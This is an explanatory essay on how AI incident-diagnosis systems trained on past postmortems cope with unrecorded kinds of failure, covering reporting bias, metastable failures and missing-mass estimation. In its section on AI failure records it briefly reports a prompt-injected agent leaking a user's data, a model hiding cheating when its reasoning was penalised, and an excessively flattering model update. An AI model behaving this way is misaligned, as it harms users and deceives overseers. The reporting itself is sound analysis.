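# Retrospective competence: how AI systems trained on records of past failures perform on failures nobody has recorded

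## The claim and the terms it needs

Companies that run large online services write accounts of their own failures, and the AI systems that now help diagnose new failures learn largely from those accounts. "Retrospective competence" describes the resulting skill at diagnosing failures that resemble those already on record, though it is not an established term. Engineers mostly refer to failures that resemble nothing on record as "novel" or "unseen" incidents.

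*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tabulates faults from one year of Microsoft's email service, including clear cases of a recurring failure and a new one. The recurring failure came up 27 times. A server ran out of network ports, the numbered channels through which a machine talks to others, and could no longer look up the addresses it needed for the mail passing through it. The sign is easy to recognize once somebody has seen it. In one such case, a single process held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 open sockets. The new failure was an attack in which someone used PowerShell, a Microsoft tool for giving commands to distant machines, to send in a malicious block of data, crashing processes across a "forest" of servers. The engineers had never seen this attack and had no guide to it, and they rated it more severe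 than the port failure.

### A weak form and a strong form

A system that has learned from that year should do well on the twenty-eighth port exhaustion. It is less clear how it would have interpreted the attack if the attack had come the day after training ended. The claim that such systems are limited by their record takes two forms. In the weak form, a system is less accurate on kinds of failure that its record lacks. In the strong form, the record sets a ceiling that no model trained on it can exceed.

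A little bookkeeping shows how far apart these are. Let *p* be the share of incidents that are of an unrecorded kind, *R* the system's accuracy on recorded kinds and *N* its accuracy on unrecorded ones. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × *N*.

The weak form is that *N* is smaller than *R*. The strong form, on its plainest reading, is that *N* cannot exceed the success rate of lucky guesses, so even a perfect *R* leaves the total at about 1 − *p*. Suppose that one incident in four is new in kind, which is close to what Chen and colleagues counted at Microsoft, and that *R* is 90%. The system then gets 80% of all incidents right if *N* is 50%, and 67.5% if *N* is zero. In the second case, more practice on old incidents cannot raise the total above 75%.

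The two forms also require different evidence. Testing the weak form means scoring the same system on both kinds of incident and looking for a gap. Even a clear gap should be interpreted with care, because new kinds of failure may be harder for everybody. Chen and colleagues report that human engineers struggle with them as well. The strong form is a universal statement, so a system that repeatedly found causes of a kind missing from its record would disprove it.

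*AI in the SRE Loop* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, states the weak form of the claim plainly. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) The post argues that models that learn from past incidents "are calibrated to incidents that have already happened", and that matching against history is least reliable when the infrastructure is new or the load unusual. It also says that wrong diagnoses cluster around novel situations, but gives no data for this. Its figure of 11% for wrong diagnoses seems to be what remains after the 89% of proposed repairs that engineers accept. The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, since engineers may be rubber-stamping repairs under pressure, a possibility the post itself raises.

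Some sellers of reliability tools recommend AI for novel failures, where, according to the claim, it is weakest. SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), an interview with the head of the company iLert, argues that because novel incidents are unpredictable, fixed instructions fall short and models that reason become essential. Gremlin's *What your AI SRE can't see*, from a company that sells deliberate failure testing, similarly recommends testing for the failures one can anticipate and AI responders for novel ones. Both companies have products to sell, but the argument deserves an answer. A written procedure is useless against a failure its author never imagined, and a model that can reason might do better but still not do well.

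### Words for breakdowns and their causes

An incident is any event that disrupts a service or degrades its quality. The evidence for what went wrong is mostly in telemetry, the data a running system produces about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open-source toolkit for collecting this data, and its *Observability primer* divides the data into logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers gathered over a period, such as an error rate) and traces (the path of a single request through many services).

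Root cause analysis, or RCA, is the search through that evidence for the fault that caused the incident. *A Goal-Driven Survey on Root Cause Analysis* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the root cause from the trigger. A sudden spike in traffic may be the trigger, while the root cause is a bug in the code that did no harm until the spike. An engineer who wants to restore the service within minutes can often make do with the trigger, or with the name of the faulty service, which is enough to roll it back to an earlier version, but a developer who wants to prevent the fault from returning needs the line of code. So a system might fail to explain a new bug and still identify the right service. Whether that counts as success depends on which of these answers the test requires.

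After the repair, teams write a postmortem, which describes the incident, its cause and how it was fixed. They also turn their frequent troubleshooting steps into guides, or runbooks, for whoever is on duty. These guides go out of date as systems change. When Microsoft added a new table of errors to a dashboard, the guide to that dashboard did not yet cover it, and engineers who followed the guide could miss the fastest way to find an answer.

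An AI system's incident corpus is all the recorded failures it can draw on, through training or by looking them up. Most of the recent systems use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write explanations. Developers have two main ways of giving it the corpus. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as old incidents labelled with their causes. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged; when an incident arrives, a search finds similar past cases and adds them to the text the model receives with the question. Chen and colleagues' diagnostic tool uses retrieval. Retrieval can use a postmortem from this morning, while a fine-tuned model contains nothing later than its last training run.

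A language model is also trained on general text, such as manuals, source code, textbooks and other firms' published postmortems, which makes it unclear what "the record" includes. A published postmortem plainly belongs to the incident corpus. A manual on how file systems allocate space describes no failure, but it could help a model work one out. The strong form is therefore much more plausible for a program trained only on one company's tickets than for a model also trained on the manual.

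Training data are the examples from which a model learns, and test data are the examples that its developers hold back to score it. Chen and colleagues used three quarters of their 653 incidents for training and a quarter for testing. How the incidents are divided matters as much as the proportions. A random split mixes early and late incidents, so the training set may contain a nearly identical incident from the day after a test case. A chronological split trains on the earlier incidents and tests on the later ones, the order in which a working system would encounter them.

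Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A case is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it is unlike what the training data would lead one to expect. The data can shift without a new kind of failure, as when an update rewords the error messages for a full disk. *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, counts model drift among the main difficulties because Google's production systems never stop changing.

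Fault injection means breaking a system on purpose, for instance by filling a disk or cutting a network link. Researchers then know the cause of the failure for certain, which they often do not with real incidents. But somebody has to think of a fault before injecting it, which is a drawback for studying failures nobody has recorded.

### Three degrees of novelty

When old log files fill a server's disk, programs that try to write to it get errors and crash. This failure is a **new instance** if the corpus already contains records of full disks. The machine and date are different, but the kind of failure and its repair are familiar.

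Now suppose the disk fills up on a database server, and the programs that depend on the database retry each failed request three times. A thousand requests a second become four thousand. The extra load slows healthy servers nearby, whose own requests begin to fail and be retried. Engineers call this a retry storm. If the corpus contains full disks and retry storms, but no retry storm caused by a full disk, this failure is a **new combination**. The most conspicuous evidence now concerns traffic, so a system that relies on resemblance to past failures could well retrieve earlier traffic surges and propose adding servers, which would not free any disk space.

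The remaining case is a **new mechanism**, a process that causes failures and that nobody has described in a postmortem or anywhere else. For example, such a process might make disk writes fail at odd hours even though the disk has free space and the hardware passes its tests. The example can't specify the process, because any mechanism we can name is already known to some extent.

The claim has hardly any force for a new instance, which is the kind of failure retrospective competence handles well. Microsoft's port exhaustion was a new instance from its second appearance onwards. For a new combination, the weak form is plausible and the strong form is not, or not obviously. The record contains all the parts, but it is an open question whether a system can put them together when the symptoms suggest a different cause. The strong form has a real chance of being true only for a new mechanism.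 Even then, engineers do find such causes without a precedent, by forming a hypothesis and checking it against telemetry and code. Anyone who defends the strong form has to explain why a model that learned from records could not do the same.

Whether a failure is new also depends on which record it is compared with and how finely that record divides failures into kinds. The Microsoft table lists two incidents under the attack that no engineer had met before, so the later one was a new instance of a kind already recorded. When Chen and colleagues' tool was first given an incident caused by a full disk, it produced the label "I/O Bottleneck", where engineers later wrote "DiskFull". The researchers rightly count the two labels as close. But full disks are a long-known problem, so although the kind was new to the tool's store of Microsoft incidents, it was almost certainly not new to the language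 model inside the tool. The case is therefore weak evidence about how such tools perform on mechanisms that nobody has described.

### Unknown unknowns

Operations engineers call the failures that worry them most "unknown unknowns". An unknown unknown is a failure that nobody has listed as possible, so no monitor, guide or test exists for it. A known unknown is a failure that someone has foreseen without knowing when it will happen. For example, engineers know that disks fill up, so they set a monitor to raise an alarm at 90%. OpenTelemetry applies "unknown unknowns" to novel problems in general, and gives the ability to handle them as a reason for observability, the property of a system that lets engineers understand it from the data it emits. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* sets a stricter standard, that engineers should be able to explain any state the system can get into, "no matter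 how novel or bizarre".

An unknown unknown is a failure that people did not anticipate. It need not involve a new mechanism, because the degrees of novelty depend on what the record contains. A retry storm that starts from a full disk has only familiar parts, but it is still an unknown unknown to a team that never thought a disk could start one.

Such failures may also raise no alarm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe conventional detection as limited to known failure modes, because alerting rules tend to be added in response to past trouble. Google's Detectr partly addresses this by searching support tickets, forum posts and social media for signs of outages that the monitors missed. A diagnostic tool that starts only after an alert can't diagnose incidents the monitors miss, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their own tool.

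### AI agents on call

The question has become practical because in 2026 companies began to have AI agents respond to alerts before the on-call engineer, the one whose phone rings at night. These agents are programs in which a language model runs queries and takes several steps on its own. In March PagerDuty (2026), an alerting and incident response company, announced an agent that would join a team's roster and could begin its diagnosis before anyone woke up. In May Resolve AI (2026) said that its agents acted as first responders for every on-call alert, typically within five minutes. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was handling thousands of production alerts a day by October. These are all vendors' statements about their own products. LogicMonitor's survey figures suggest a slower spread, since 18% of respondents said that their organisation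 had already implemented AI agents and 38% planned to within twelve months.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis to the ticket that ruled out rival explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on duty read it and typed one sentence. This is a large gain when the failure is familiar, but when it is unfamiliar the engineer may start from a diagnosis that reads well and is wrong. tianpan.co describes how a confident wrong diagnosis can keep a whole team pursuing the wrong cause for 45 minutes.

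Google's rules for its own agents already allow for something like the weak form. On Google's autonomy scale, an agent at the second-highest level may act without approval in well-defined scenarios, while humans still handle novel situations that take several steps to resolve. Vendors disagree about how useful past incidents are. PagerDuty advertises models built on 16 years of historical data, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that builds skills from how a team resolved earlier incidents. When ResolveAI introduced a new model in November, it argued almost the reverse, that incidents stay private, root causes are never written down, and the answer exists only in the running system.

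## Which failures get written down

ResolveAI, which has a product to sell, complains that root causes never get written down. Public records partly support the complaint. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 incident reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google published about their cloud services between 2016 and 2024. Its analysis of root causes is limited to Microsoft's 127 reports, about 4% of the total, because Amazon and Google don't give causes in detail.

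Companies decide whether to publish a failure report only after somebody has noticed the failure, judged it worth reporting, investigated it, settled on a cause and written the report. Many failures drop out during these earlier steps.

### From event to text

Suppose an online shop's payment service starts losing one order in 5,000. The monitor raises an alarm when 1% of orders fail, so no alarm goes off, and the few customers who notice order again. A fault like this leaves no written record. People tend to write alerting rules after something goes wrong, so the faults that no rule covers probably haven't hurt anybody much yet.

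One evening the losses jump to 2% and the alarm goes off. An experienced engineer recognises a pattern in the memory graph, restarts the service and closes the alert six minutes later without opening an incident. Most alerts have to be closed without a written account because there are so many of them. Genkin (2025), in *The Future of AI*, puts Microsoft's volume at over a hundred thousand service alerts a month, too many to write a postmortem for each. The company's records therefore leave out near misses, the events that could have done serious harm but didn't, as well as the expert's repair and the knowledge that made it quick.

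A month later the service fails for an hour, and this time there is an incident to investigate, but some of the evidence is gone. Restarting the service cleared its memory, and the telemetry from that first evening may have been deleted to save storage costs. Prometheus, a widely used open-source program for collecting metrics, keeps 15 days of data by default. Once the service is processing orders again, the engineers have other work to do, and some investigations stop at "resolved after restart" without finding a cause.

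Even if the team finds the cause, the company may keep it private. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2020) reported that many organisations had grown wary of giving precise root causes, and that media coverage of outages was often vague or wrong. Outsiders have had to rely on that coverage and on what companies publish. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 headline news items and public postmortems to study 597 outages at 32 internet services. Outsiders also have no official investigator to turn to. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no counterpart to the American institutions that evaluate the reliability of cars.

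Secrecy limits some AI systems more than others. A model fine-tuned inside Microsoft can learn from Microsoft's private postmortems, while a general-purpose language model can learn only from what companies publish. Neither can learn from an alert that an engineer closed without a note.

These losses may not fall evenly on familiar and new kinds of failure, and small differences at each step compound. Suppose that a quarter of a company's failures are of a new kind, and that a familiar failure has a 90% chance of getting through each of the five steps before publication, while a new kind has a 70% chance. Then 59% of the familiar failures and 17% of the new kinds end up in a written account. New kinds make up about 9% of the record, although they were 25% of the failures.

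These rates are made up, so they can't establish the direction of the bias, and it could run the other way. Yet another full disk gets a one-line ticket, while an unusual outage across half a continent gets weeks of study and a long postmortem. A record may well include most of the unusual large failures but hardly any of the unusual small ones. Either way, nobody can determine the true share of new kinds of failure from a company's files alone.

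### How hindsight shapes the account

Suppose the shop's team does work out what happened. A library update had introduced a memory leak, somebody had set a time limit too long, and a sale had doubled the traffic. The service would have stayed up if any one of these had been absent, but the postmortem form has room for only one root cause.

Microsoft's teams had forms much like this. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe the common practice of giving each postmortem a single cause from an improvised list. They call this error-prone and say one cause can't capture everything that contributed to an incident. Their presentation of the work shows one team's list with the entry "Network", another's with "DC Networking" and a third's with "Code bug", so the same failure could get a different label depending on who had been on duty.

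Microsoft researchers developed a shared hierarchy of tags to replace earlier lists of incident causes. It covers contributing factors from thousands of incidents, but according to Microsoft's *AutoARTS* page, it contains only causes observed in real incidents and grows slowly as engineers discover new ones. Until someone adds a tag for a new cause, the incident has to go under the nearest existing tag or stay untagged. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories may also miss incident types that don't fit "pre-set buckets". Classifying incidents is hard even when the report states the cause. On Microsoft's reports, the best of six language models tested chose the same cause category as the human annotators 74% of the time.

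A single label can also leave most of an outage unexplained. Late on 19 October 2025, the entry for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, went blank in DNS, the directory programs use to look up each other's addresses. According to the timeline in IETF's *Cloud outages fast and slow*, engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 the next morning, but Amazon's service for renting virtual servers had trouble until 1:50 in the afternoon. The label "empty DNS entry" correctly describes what started the outage but doesn't by itself explain the last eleven hours.

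People who write postmortems also know what caused the failure, so they mention the symptoms that turned out to matter and leave out the afternoon the team spent on the wrong server. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* is valuable because it includes the wrong leads the team followed.

In Facebook's data centres, several cables ran between each pair of switches, the devices that direct network traffic. A formula assigned each connection to one of them, which should have spread the traffic evenly. Sometimes most of the active connections ended up on one cable, which overloaded and dropped data while the others sat idle. For two years the engineers treated this as a fault in the switches and had the formula changed whenever the imbalance appeared. As the company grew, this stopped working. When they moved traffic off an overloaded cable, the problem often moved with it. The fault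 appeared on several manufacturers' equipment, sometimes after a large data transfer, sometimes after a hardware failure, and sometimes after a burst of database queries.

The affected cables always carried traffic between certain databases and the servers that cached their contents, which was the only reliable clue. Each piece of software looked correct. The engineers made more progress by imagining that the components were conspiring and asking how they could be passing messages to each other. They found that the signal was delay. The cache servers kept a pile of open database connections, always took the next one from the top, and put each back on top when its query finished. When 50 or 100 queries went out at once, those on the congested cable finished last, so their connections landed on top and got the next round of traffic. The engineers fixed the problem by having the servers reuse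 the connection that had been idle longest.

A labelled training example reduces all this to one overloaded link, caused by the connection reuse policy and fixed by changing that policy. The example is accurate and would be useful if the same failure happened again. But it doesn't explain how to stop suspecting the switches, or why anyone would look at code that had barely changed since a year before the trouble began.

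A typical postmortem gives a short list of symptoms, which the author chose after learning the cause, and then states the cause. A model trained to predict such text therefore gets practice at going from selected evidence to a settled conclusion. It gets little practice at handling a live incident, where nobody has selected the evidence and the engineer has to decide what to check next and when to give up on an idea. But general-purpose models also learn from bug trackers and forum threads, where people guess wrong in public, and developers can train models on whole investigations instead.

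### Metastable failures before they had a name

Facebook called the overloaded cable a "metastable failure state" because the overload outlasted whatever had set it off. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), a paper at the HotOS workshop on operating systems, used "metastable" to name a whole class of such failures. The class is a useful test case because these failures had been happening for years before anybody grouped them together.

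Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of earlier answers, which handles 90% of requests. The service can now accept 3,000 requests a second and pass only 300 to the database. Huang and colleagues call this state "vulnerable". Running the service this way is far more efficient than rejecting everything above 300 requests a second, and it works as long as the cache does.

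Now suppose the cache loses its contents. All 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Most of them time out, and the programs that sent them try again. The cache refills only from answers the database returns in time, so it stays almost empty and the failure continues even after the cache hardware is working again. The operator has to turn traffic away until fewer than 300 requests a second remain, then let it back in as the cache fills.

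Nothing in this example is defective once the cache server is working again. Huang and colleagues stress that the root cause of a metastable failure is the way the system behaves under load, not a bug or broken hardware. That behavior follows from design choices that save work under normal conditions. Someone filling in a form that requires a single cause will therefore tend to record the trigger. In about 45% of the cases they studied, the triggers included engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change or a dormant bug.

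Before 2021, engineers described various instances as overload, cascading failures, retry storms or death spirals. They continued to use such names after the paper appeared. Huang and colleagues cite another, "persistent congestion", from Amazon's report on its outage in December 2021, six months after the workshop.

Past public postmortems contain examples of metastable failures, so it is hard to take literally Bronson and colleagues' description of them as black swans, outliers "because nothing in the past points to their possibility". In the follow-up study, researchers searched over 600 public postmortems and found 21 metastable failures (Huang, 2022). At least 16 of these happened before Bronson and colleagues' HotOS paper appeared. The oldest was an Amazon outage in April 2011 that lasted almost 67 hours. The team also attributes at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a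 decade to metastable failures. Some of these identifications are uncertain. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

Brooker (2021), in a blog post that otherwise recommends the HotOS paper, objects that it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The objection has merit, and it matters for a language model, which may have been trained on the control engineering literature. But each outage could still surprise an operator who had never met the idea.

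So the record already contained this class of failure, under half a dozen names. A retrieval system that compares wording could easily miss that a "death spiral" and "persistent congestion" are related, and would then treat a failure its corpus already describes as new. Counting kinds of failure by their labels misses the same connections, which will distort any estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next failure is of an unrecorded kind.

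The case is also weak evidence against the strong form of the claim. The old reports held enough information for Huang and colleagues to recognise the class, but they already knew what they were looking for, and Bronson and colleagues drew on years of running such systems. The survey therefore can't show whether a model could have formed the concept from the pre-2021 reports alone.

Once metastable failures had a name, researchers could start predicting them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to work out when a service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for the same purpose, and still describes metastability as "a new failure mode" fourteen years after that Amazon outage.

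### Records of AI failures

People also keep records of AI failures, but these are thinner than the cloud companies' files. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which began as a spreadsheet in 2018. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Anyone can submit a report, and human reviewers check it. The entries range from deepfakes to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter.

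Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, judge that this database and others like it often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors come from civil society and can't see inside the systems they report on. The developers can, but McGregor notes that product liability makes accidents and malfunctions politically difficult to collect. A developer's frank account of a fault could help other engineers avoid it, but it could also give plaintiffs evidence.

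A small trial at MIT suggests that incident reports leave much open to interpretation. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents using only the database's reports. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers list incomplete reports among the likely reasons for the disagreement, along with differences in the reviewers' experience and categories that call for judgement. Ten incidents are too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

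Failures of AI agents pose an additional problem because the evidence is often in what the agent read and wrote while working. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading a web page with hidden instructions. A news report can establish that the data leaked, but usually not whether the developer had failed to filter the agent's inputs or how the agent had interpreted the page, because public reports leave out the browser history and the "chain of thought", the working text a model produces before it acts. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

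Records of that kind would preserve the wrong turns that a postmortem omits, but they wouldn't guarantee an explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour, so even a complete chain of thought can mislead. They also cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its own model but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

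Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a public reporting system that would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and keep reporting of milder ones voluntary. They fear that a broader requirement would discourage participation or bury useful reports under poor ones. This seems administratively sensible, but minor oddities, where a new kind of failure might first appear, would be recorded only if someone chose to report them.

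Experience in aviation suggests that voluntary reporting can capture many failures. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that America's Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. Such programmes can collect near misses as well as accidents, provided that people don't expect to be fined for reporting, and Wei and Heim note that systems built for learning are rarely also used to assign blame. One study they cite estimates that the agency records 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, with at least ten other reporting systems supplementing the main one.

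A cloud company with a similar scheme would recover much of what the payment service lost, including the alert that the engineer closed in six minutes. The 91% is less encouraging about unfamiliar failures, because bird strikes are collisions rather than near misses, and every pilot has a name for them. High coverage of a named category doesn't show how many unnamed problems people report, and no scheme can collect a fault that nobody has noticed. But a voluntary scheme can let a pilot describe an odd vibration before anyone knows its cause, as long as the form has room for a written description as well as boxes to tick.

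## How often the next failure is of a new kind

Chen and colleagues found that 163 of the 653 incidents (24.96%) in their year of data from Microsoft's email service had a root cause category that had not come up before. The rest were repeats, and 93.80% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days.

The first figure appears to count each category's first appearance during the year, which makes it an average that includes the opening weeks, when nearly every incident was new to the record. A server running out of ports in the first week would have counted as new even if the engineers had already dealt with ten such failures. By the end of the year the record was much fuller, so fewer incidents should have been new, and the figure probably overstates the chance that tomorrow's incident will be new. For a diagnostic system in use, the relevant figure is the missing mass at the end of the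 year, which is the probability that the next incident belongs to a kind not yet in the record.

### Estimating the missing mass

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate uses only the number of incidents in the record and the number of singletons, the kinds of failure that appear exactly once.

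Imagine taking one incident out of the record and checking whether its kind appears among the other 652. If it doesn't, that incident would have been new to anyone who had only the other 652 to go on. This happens only when the incident is a singleton. Do the same for every incident in turn, and the share that would have been new is

missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* the number of incidents.

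If incidents are independent of one another, the expected number of singletons in *n* incidents, divided by *n*, equals the average missing mass after *n* − 1 incidents. Take a kind of failure that makes up a share *q* of all incidents. The chance that it is absent from the first *n* − 1 incidents and then appears in the next one is *q*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the average missing mass after *n* − 1 incidents. The chance that the same kind appears exactly once in *n* incidents is *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), because its one appearance can fall in any of *n* places. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, which is therefore *n* times the average missing mass.

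If 100 of Microsoft's 163 categories had appeared only once, the estimate would be 100/653, or 15.3%. The 100 is hypothetical, since the published percentages don't reveal the true number. The system in the earlier example, right on 90% of recorded kinds and on no new ones, would then score 76% rather than 67.5%. The true estimate must be below 24.96%, because it could reach that figure only if all 163 categories had appeared once, and the port failure appeared 27 times.

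If incidents are independent, chance adds little error to the estimate. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, put its average squared error at no more than about 0.62/*n* for *n* incidents, whatever the mix of kinds. For 653 incidents, that is a typical error of at most about three percentage points.

The estimate also tends to be slightly too high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use it to help developers decide when software is ready for release. They treat each tester's encounter with a defect as an incident and each distinct defect as a kind. They attribute the overstatement to counting every singleton as a sign of unseen defects, although some are fairly common defects that happened to turn up once. The effect is small because, as the derivation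 above shows, the estimate on average equals the missing mass one incident earlier, and one more incident can only reduce the missing mass.

In their simulations with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass 27.7%. But the estimate was at or above the truth in only 53% of the samples. The "upper bound" of the title therefore holds for the average over many samples, but a company with a single small record has nearly an even chance of getting an estimate that is too low.

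Reporting habits can cause a much larger overstatement of how often the next failure is of a new kind. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that people file most defects in public archives once, however many users run into them, so a bug that stopped a thousand people can look as if it happened only once. They therefore recommend using data that a program collects automatically each time a user meets a defect. An incident record has the same problem if engineers write up the first failure of a kind and close the later ones without a note.

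### Bugs as species

Ecologists have a similar problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of rain forest. They found 6,144 species and still had to estimate how many they had missed.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, a form of testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make the software misbehave. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the behaviour it causes, such as a crash at a particular line, to the animal's species. If a week of fuzzing has produced no crash, then a crash would be a new species, so its probability can't be larger than the missing mass, the probability that the next input reveals a new species. The tester can estimate the missing mass from the singletons,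 the species seen exactly once, and so estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk without having found a bug.

Böhme tried this on six security-critical open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more inputs. This is encouraging because the inputs weren't independent, since the fuzzer chose new ones based partly on what earlier ones had found. But a fuzzer can produce millions of inputs, while Microsoft's email service had 653 incidents, so estimates from its records may be less accurate.

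Böhme's roadmap also gives a formula for the total number of kinds, seen and unseen. If *S* kinds have appeared so far and *f*₂ of them have appeared exactly twice, the total is about

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

To continue the hypothetical example, suppose that 25 of Microsoft's categories appeared twice. The estimated total is then 163 + 100²/50, or 363 categories, which leaves 200 unrecorded. Together these would account for 15.3% of future incidents, so each would occur on average once in about 1,300 incidents, or once in two years. By the same method, a second year of postmortems would add about 79 new categories, compared with 163 in the first year, and the share of incidents in unrecorded categories would fall from 15% to about 9%.

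Böhme discusses an old objection to estimates of this kind, made by the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at the loads in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software doesn't behave smoothly, so a tested case is little guide to an untested one. Böhme replies that the newer statistical methods don't require smoothness. This seems right for estimating frequency, since the singleton count doesn't depend on any resemblance between kinds. But Rushby's point still matters for diagnosis. An engineer who knows that 15% of next year's incidents will be of a new kind still doesn't know what they will be, and a diagnostic system has to work out their causes from the failures it already knows.

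The guarantee also covers only failures that a person or a tool can recognise. A fuzzer that detects only memory errors will miss an input that gives an attacker extra privileges without causing one. An estimate from incident records likewise predicts the next incident that engineers will record, and leaves out faults that never set off an alarm.

### Why live services are harder to predict

Böhme suggests restoring a program to the same state before each test, so that one test can't affect the next. Nobody can do this with a live service, so incidents can come in runs. A half-finished repair lets the same failure return the next day, or one bad update breaks servers all week. Microsoft's 20-day figure suggests that runs are common there.

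When failures of the same kind occur in runs, the Good-Turing estimate is too low, sometimes by a lot. If each kind of failure in a service happened on two consecutive days and never again, no kind would appear exactly once in the record, so the estimate would be zero, even though every second incident would be of a new kind.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) analyse a sequence in which each item usually repeats the previous one but is occasionally a fresh draw from a very large set of equally likely kinds. If the chance of a fresh draw is 10%, the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 10%. Yet a kind drawn independently of the record would be new at least three quarters of the time, if the number of possible kinds is large compared with the length of the record.

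Their remedy is to ignore incidents close in time to a given incident when checking whether its kind appears elsewhere. For Microsoft's data, leaving out somewhat more than 20 days on either side would make sense. A category that appeared five times in March and never again has no singletons under the ordinary method, but all five incidents would count as new under this one. The adjusted method would forecast an incident next autumn better than one tomorrow, which may well repeat something from this week. A company with many runs of the same kind of incident could have a low chance of a new kind of failure tomorrow and a high one six months from now.

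A longer gap also gives the service more time to change. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that an archive covering many releases mixes many populations of defects, so the share of future defects it covers keeps changing. Microsoft's email service had about 54 incidents a month. If updates introduced five new kinds of failure each month, and each caused at least one incident, new kinds would always make up at least 9% of incidents, however long the record grew. Some older entries would also describe failures of code that no longer exists.

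Repairs also change the share of failures that are new. If Microsoft's engineers had permanently fixed enough causes to prevent half of the 490 repeat incidents, the same 163 new failures would have made up 40% of a total of 408. A diagnostic tool that was good only at repeats would have got a lower overall score, although the service had become more reliable. A high share of new failures can therefore be a sign of good maintenance, and comparing this share between two companies is a poor way to judge which runs the safer service.

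A repair can also expose hidden failures. If a crash at the sign-in page stops every tester, the record contains one very common defect and no defects seen only once, so the estimate is zero. Once the developers fix the crash, users reach the code beyond the sign-in page for the first time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a defect to a closed door and present their estimate as applying only to the software in its current state.

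The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If six postmortems describe a metastable failure under six different names, they add six singletons to the record, but they add none once somebody recognises them as the same failure. Incidents without a known cause are a bigger problem. When *Cloud Uptime Archive* compared the causes that Microsoft and Google gave for their cloud failures, it had to leave out 122 events, or 45.69%, because the reports gave no root cause. Labelling all 122 "unknown" would add no singletons, while treating each as its own kind would add 122, so this choice alone could move the estimate by more than 45 percentage points.

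The right way to categorize incidents depends on the purpose. For diagnosis, it makes most sense to group two incidents together if solving the first would help somebody solve the second. "Network" is too broad because it covers both a cut cable and a wrong address, and a separate category for every machine would be too narrow. An estimate of the missing mass is useful only to the extent that the categories it uses meet this criterion.

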